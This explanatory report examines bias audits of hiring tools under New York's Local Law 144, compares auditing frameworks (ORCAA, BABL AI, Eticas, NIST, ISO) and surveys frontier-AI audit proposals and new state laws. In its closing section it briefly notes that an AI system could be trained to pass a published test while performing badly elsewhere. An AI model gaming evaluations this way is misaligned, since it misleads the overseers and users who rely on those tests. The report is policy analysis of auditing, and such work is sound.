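In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the bias audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20% of the reports, and BABL AI produced 16%. The paper names eight of the auditors. ORCAA is not among them, but it may be one of the other three.

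In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is less alarming than it sounds, because each audit can contain more than twenty ratios, some for very small groups. In the city's worked example, every ratio for sex alone or race alone is above 0.8, but the ratio for Native American and Alaska Native women is 0.789. Only 17 women in this group applied, and 7 were selected. If the tool had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules also let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so one auditor could lawfully publish the low ratio while another omitted it.

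Auditors also disagreed about how to calculate the ratio. The law requires auditors to compare each group with the most selected one, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1. Most of these were DCI's audits of HireVue tools.

The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools seemed to draw on the same underlying analyses. Gerchick and colleagues found repeated results only in audits by DCI, and all but one case involved HireVue tools. The city allows vendors to pool data from several employers, so the repeats may be legal, but they are of little use to someone applying to JetBlue, who can't tell from them how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants.

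For tools that score candidates, auditors must calculate the share of each group that scores above the median. But employers set their own cut-offs. If a company interviews only the top tenth, men and women could be equally likely to score above the median even though one group is much less likely to get an interview.

### Missing applicants

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Auditors must report how many such people there were but leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If the tool rejected all of them, the group's selection rate would be as low as it could be, and if it selected all of them, as high:

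lowest rate = selected ÷ (known + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (known + unknown)

Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the group with the highest selection rate has a rate of 0.5. The reported ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. But suppose another 50 applicants didn't report their group. If all 50 belong to the first group, its selection rate could be as low as 40 ÷ 150, or 0.27, if none of them were selected, and as high as 90 ÷ 150, or 0.6, if all of them were. Dividing these rates by 0.5 gives a ratio between 0.53 and 1.2, so the group could face a serious disadvantage or none.

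Under this method, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors could narrow the range by publishing how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If the tool selected 20 of the 50 in the example, the group's rate would be lowest with all 30 rejected applicants and none of the selected ones in the group (40 ÷ 130), and highest with the reverse (60 ÷ 120). The ratio would then lie between 0.62 and 1.

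Another solution is to infer people's race and sex, as ORCAA offers to do. The city's guidance forbids this: "Imputed or inferred data cannot be used to conduct a bias audit." ORCAA could still provide inferred figures as an extra analysis, and its offer doesn't show that it has ever used them in a required audit. The ban prevents errors from inference but leaves the demographic data incomplete.

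### Who complied

The mandate led few reluctant companies to hire auditors. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for audits on the websites of 391 employers. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 155 Cornell undergraduates spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed listings. Gerchick and colleagues report that the study identified only 13 different audit reports. Their own longer search found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

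A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, which is why Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance". The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. BABL AI had warned the city that employers rarely use tools this way, or can easily argue that they don't. An employer who tells recruiters to consider the score alongside a CV may not need an audit.

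Employers who did break the law risked little. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Using an unaudited tool for thirty days could cost an employer up to $44,000 if the city found out. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. City officials had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144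 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt told employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, but they were writing for DCI, which sells the audits.

### How much depended on who paid

Some of what went wrong in New York looks like a problem of independence. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found from 2023, 13 were followed by a new report in 2024, and almost all of those came from the same auditor. BABL AI declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published BABL AI audit that a tool had failed. One audit by another firm, Conductor AI, used scores from a random number generator instead of real applicants' scores. Random scores will usually show little bias, whatever the tool does. A stricter auditor might have refused the job, but the city had also set no requirements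 for test data.

The 53% figure is evidence against leniency, since auditors working for employers and vendors regularly published ratios below the usual threshold. The law may have helped by prescribing the calculation, which left auditors less room to be lenient than in an audit like ORCAA's of HireVue. New York did not assign auditors at random or pay some of them from a public fund, so its audits can't show how much the source of payment affected the results.

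Most of the other failures would have happened even if the city had paid the auditors. They would still have had to work with the same missing data and unrealistic median, and would never have seen the tools that employers decided were exempt. To fix those problems, New York would have to cover more tools, collect better data and check whether employers comply.

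## Standards and accreditation: ORCAA, Eticas, BABL AI and NIST compared

New York's rules specified what auditors had to calculate but didn't set a passing result. ORCAA's public statements seem to conflict on whether a fuller standard is possible. Its website says there "cannot be a universal algorithmic auditing checklist", because context matters too much. But O'Neil told AlgorithmWatch that lawmakers should set "explicit", "rule-based" criteria for how an algorithm can comply with each law.

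### One process, different rules

In her 2023 note for the OECD, O'Neil suggests that regulators follow the same three steps everywhere but work out the details separately for each use of an algorithm.

The regulator starts by listing harms. Each entry names a group and an outcome where that group doing worse would be a problem, such as women and invitations to interview. The regulator then turns each harm into a measurement, which also determines the data that companies must hand over. Finally, it sets the reporting rules: whom the requirement covers, who may conduct audits and how often, who reads the reports, whether there is a threshold, and what happens to a company that misses it.

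O'Neil's example is the settlement over bias in Facebook's housing advertisements. The settlement specified a harm, a statistical measure, a reporting schedule and thresholds. Local Law 144 does about half of this, because it specifies the measurement but not a threshold or a remedy.

ORCAA objects to a single list for hiring, insurance and medicine, while O'Neil wants explicit rules within each field. The two positions are compatible, but somebody still has to choose the numbers for the thresholds, and ORCAA's own slides on car insurance used letters in their place.

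Even with a complete set of rules, an auditor would have to decide whether the company's data is good enough to support the measurement, whether it is acceptable to infer applicants' sex if nobody recorded it, and whether a gap has a legitimate explanation that the law doesn't cover. An auditor may also find a serious harm that the regulator never listed, and O'Neil's scheme has no rule for that case.

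### How the four approaches work

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) says that people use "audit", "impact assessment" and "assurance" so interchangeably that the words risk losing their meaning. ORCAA, BABL AI, Eticas and NIST, for example, offer very different things under these headings.

BABL AI models its work on financial auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by its staff, describes an assurance audit called a "criterion audit". The auditor first learns how the system works. The company then submits documents to show that it meets published criteria, and the auditor checks whether the documents are true, for example by reading communication logs or watching staff rerun a calculation. The public report states whether the company met each criterion and gives an overall opinion, and the system receives a certificate recording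 the outcome.

BABL AI wrote fourteen main criteria for Local Law 144. Eight concern the impact ratios, including whether the company can justify what it counts as a positive outcome. Three cover whether someone in the company is accountable for bias and actually does the job, and three cover a risk assessment. The last six go beyond what the city requires.

Under these criteria, the company runs the tests and the auditor reviews them. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's calculations, but BABL AI publishes its criteria in advance, and its procedure includes a check of the evidence. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* acknowledges that an auditor who tests the system directly may be better protected against rubber-stamping.

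None of the fourteen criteria sets a minimum impact ratio, so a company can pass with a poor ratio if its paperwork is in order. A "pass" means that the company analysed bias properly and put someone in charge of it, but a job applicant could easily mistake it for a finding that the tool is fair. The lack of a minimum may help explain why Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit that a tool had failed.

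Eticas, founded by Gemma Galdón-Clavell, audits organisations with or without their cooperation. She set out the cooperative version in a checklist for the European Data Protection Board. The auditor collects documentation on the model and maps the system around it. The auditor then looks for each point where bias could enter, from the training data to the final human decision, and tests for it. Galdón-Clavell told IAPP that some clients had bought platforms to detect and reduce bias, and Eticas had to tell them "that's not what it's doing".

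When an organisation won't cooperate, Eticas conducts what it calls an adversarial audit, a form of outsider audit. It took this approach with VioGén, the software Spanish police use to estimate the risk that a woman's abuser will attack her again. Eticas had no access to the system's internals, so it relied on public records and interviews with women whose cases the system had assessed.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework isn't an audit at all. NIST published it in 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and it has four functions:

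- **Govern** covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's attitude to risk.
- **Map** means establishing what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect.
- **Measure** means testing and tracking the risks.
- **Manage** means deciding which risks to deal with first, and doing so.

NIST's framework lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate, and NIST doesn't certify anyone for following it. A 2023 presidential order directed NIST to build on the framework with benchmarks for auditing AI, but the order is no longer in force. The framework has gained some legal weight in Texas, where a law in force since January 2026 can shield a company from liability if it follows NIST's guidance, or a comparable framework, and finds a violation through its own internal review.

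ORCAA also has a tie to NIST, as a founding member of the consortium around its AI Safety Institute.

| | What is examined | Criteria | Who sees the result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAA | One algorithm in one use | Mostly concerns that stakeholders raise, plus relevant law | The client, which usually decides whether to publish | Priority concerns and remedies |
| BABL AI | The company's bias tests, governance and risk assessment | A published list derived from a law or standard | The public, at least in summary | Pass or fail, with an opinion |
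| Eticas, with cooperation | The system from its data to its effects | A checklist of documents and tests, adapted to the system | The client, with a version for the public | Findings and recommended changes |
| Eticas, without cooperation | Effects visible from outside | Harms that the auditors choose to investigate | The public | Findings |
| NIST framework | The organisation's handling of AI risk | Voluntary outcomes; the organisation sets its own tolerance | The organisation | None |

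### One hiring tool, four answers

Suppose a tool scores applicants and puts the highest scorers in a top tier, which 120 of 400 men and 90 of 400 women reach. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the impact ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Now suppose that 200 of the men and 100 of the women have five years' experience. The tool puts 45% of experienced applicants and 15% of the others in the top tier, whatever their sex:

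men: (200 × 0.45) + (200 × 0.15) = 90 + 30 = 120

women: (100 × 0.45) + (300 × 0.15) = 45 + 45 = 90

Experience accounts for the whole gap. ORCAA would ask whether experience is a legitimate reason to prefer someone for this job. If it is, the gap disappears from the adjusted result, and if not, the gap is a problem for the employer. ORCAA would also ask about people the ratio doesn't cover, such as disabled applicants.

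The tool could pass BABL AI's audit if the company had calculated the 0.75 correctly, tested whether chance could explain it, assessed the risks and made someone responsible for them.

With the company's help, Eticas could trace where the preference for experience came from. Without that help, auditors might submit pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's sex. They would find no disparity, because the tool treats equally experienced men and women alike. They would need data on the real applicants to discover the 0.75.

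An employer following the NIST framework would measure the gap and decide for itself whether to accept it, and would not have to tell anyone outside the company.

All of these results could be accurate at once. A reader who sees only "no bias found" or "passed" can't tell which question the auditor asked, or that someone had to decide whether five years' experience matters for the job.

### The auditors' association

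O'Neil, Galdón-Clavell and Shea Brown, BABL AI's chief executive, all sell audits and helped found the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Other founders include the researchers Rumman Chowdhury, Jacob Metcalf and Mona Sloane. IAPP dates the association to late 2023, but Werner (2023), in *BABL AI’s CEO, Dr. Shea Brown, helps Establish International Association*, traces it to a conference in Barcelona in November 2022. The founders probably agreed to create it about a year before they announced it.

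They planned to certify auditors, hold conferences and promote good practice. Galdón-Clavell also hoped that the association would eventually investigate members who broke its standards. Such investigations would provide some of the discipline that auditors lack when their clients pay them, although an association of auditors has an interest in going easy on its members.

There is little evidence that the association has delivered this. When BABL AI updated its announcement in January 2026, it cited growing demand for credible auditors but did not mention any certificate from the association or any investigation of a member. According to BABL AI, Brown did represent the association at a California hearing, where he testified in favour of a bill to register AI auditors.

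Training courses for algorithm auditors exist, but BABL AI's staff write that auditors still learn mostly on the job. They also admit that a firm that sets itself strict independence rules risks losing clients to laxer competitors. A voluntary certificate would carry the same risk unless buyers or regulators required it.

### Accreditation under ISO standards

Accreditation is further along for AI management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation follows to control its use of AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, lists what such a system needs. An outside body can certify that a company meets the standard, and an accreditation body can check that the certifier is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certifiers.

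This establishes who checks the auditor, which New York left open. But the company still chooses and pays the certifier, and the certificate covers the company's procedures. The employer in the example could earn a certificate by reviewing its impact ratios every quarter and recording why it accepted 0.75.

Some newer schemes add technical tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, an AI insurance company. It combines an established examination of security controls with a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly tests. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments, so she has a commercial interest in such requirements. She concedes, however, that good methods can't guarantee credible results if the assessors lack expertise or independence.

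### A board to write the standards

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed standards are the wrong goal because AI systems change too fast. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new model and became able to process and generate images. A standard written for the first version would have missed much of what the later one could do. They want a permanent board to keep revising the standards, with developers, auditors, regulators and people affected by AI taking part. The board could also accredit auditors.

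They object to letting industry write the standards mainly because companies will tend to choose standards they can already meet, and because voluntary schemes can create an impression of oversight that heads off regulation. They single out the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, as a body that could keep the industry in control of standards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) has since published its members' practices for outside assessments, which it recommends "where appropriate". If a company decides when an assessment is appropriate, it can avoid the ones it expects to go badly.

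The case against industry control is strong, but a board with developers on it could be captured too. Manheim and colleagues admit this and argue only that working openly would make the board's progress easier to see. They leave its funding and structure to a coalition that includes the companies.

They are also unclear about what the board would do. They write that audits should establish facts and leave requirements to regulators, but later say that standards groups should define tests a model must pass before its developer may continue. In finance, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, one of the bodies they model their board on, writes the rules for companies' accounts, while a separate board sets rules for the auditors of public companies. AI hiring tools need both kinds of rule, one to set the acceptable impact ratio and the other to set how an auditor must check it.

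They also want auditors to report serious failures even after the company has fixed them, because a quiet repair hides how the company came to build an unsafe system. This would change client-paid audits considerably. ORCAA's public report on HireVue disclosed one such failure, which involved short answers. The Pymetrics contract delayed such disclosure but did not prevent it.

### Auditing frontier AI

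Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, the kind of system O'Neil thought nobody could audit comprehensively. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that audits of these models will offer different degrees of confidence, and proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to label them.

Level 1, the best of current practice, is a time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on what the company says. At level 2, the auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The authors recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, which would make the result strong enough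 to support an international treaty.

Similar labels would help with ordinary audits. ORCAA's report on HireVue, for example, could have carried one meaning "relies on the company's own tests".

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, and use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for lenient terms. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would expire when those conditions change. Expiring findings would also suit hiring tools, since a vendor can retrain a model the day after its annual audit.

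The lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on audit standards. AVERI doesn't conduct audits, so it has no audit clients, but its funding raises questions about its independence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that its donors include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of frontier AI companies. The AI Underwriting Company is the insurer behind the certification that Desai describes, so it sells its own standard while funding research on audit standards.

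### New laws on who may audit

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency, by 1 January 2028, to certify independent organisations that can test AI models (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, unregistered people may not conduct "covered" audits, which assess the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A digest of the bill on CalMatters adds that the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors.

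Auditors paid by their clients might not want to risk losing their place on the register. But registration alone doesn't show that an auditor is competent, and the definition may not cover voluntary audits that companies commission for publicity. It probably would not have covered ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which no law required.

OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would set separate rules while national and international standards were still developing. Separate rules are a real drawback, but the objection would be stronger if the other standards had a firm date.

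In July 2026 Illinois went further and required major frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A Chicago Tribune column, which Bramwell (2026) reposted as *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complained that the law relies on a profession that does not exist. New York had a similar problem in 2023, and auditors there calculated the same ratio in different ways.

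The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that OpenAI has endorsed, would require outside safety reviews of AI companies' technology, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but wants records made at the time of each decision and verification that is truly independent. The White House reached a voluntary accord with AI companies on 29 September. The accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators but, as Desai points out, does not define who qualifies or what independence requires.

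Banning financial stakes is not enough to define independence. Stan reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack involving OpenAI's agents. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A rule about audit fees would not cover either kind of dependence.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. Of these schemes, it comes closest to addressing both evaluators' competence and how they are paid.

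### The danger of box-ticking

ORCAA's warning about universal checklists applies to all these plans. An auditor with a fixed list may check every item and still overlook the harm that matters most. A threshold can become a target. If regulators required an impact ratio of 0.8, a vendor might adjust its tool until it reached 0.81 and then stop. Developers could also train an AI system on a published test, so that it does well on the test and badly elsewhere.

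Vague standards, by contrast, are too easy to pass, BABL AI's staff warn. They also give a lenient auditor more discretion. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is notoriously difficult to build an AI evaluation that measures what the assessor intends. Flexible standards let auditors replace a bad test, but an auditor could use the same freedom to choose a convenient one.

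Manheim and colleagues favour broad principles backed by some minimum rules, and cite accounting research that principles lead to better audits. Brundage and colleagues would likewise standardise the process but let auditors choose methods and widen the scope when they find something unexpected. This answers the box-ticking objection well as long as someone checks how auditors use their freedom. Otherwise, client-paid auditors would again be making judgement calls that nobody reviews.

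For a hiring tool, a regulator could set the formula for calculating the tool's ratio, the data employers must keep and the threshold below which they must investigate. Publishing the ratio would also let applicants and competitors distinguish a tool that scores 0.81 from one that scores 0.99. The auditor would still have to look for harms the formula doesn't measure, as ORCAA does in its interviews, and explain publicly why it did or didn't pursue them.
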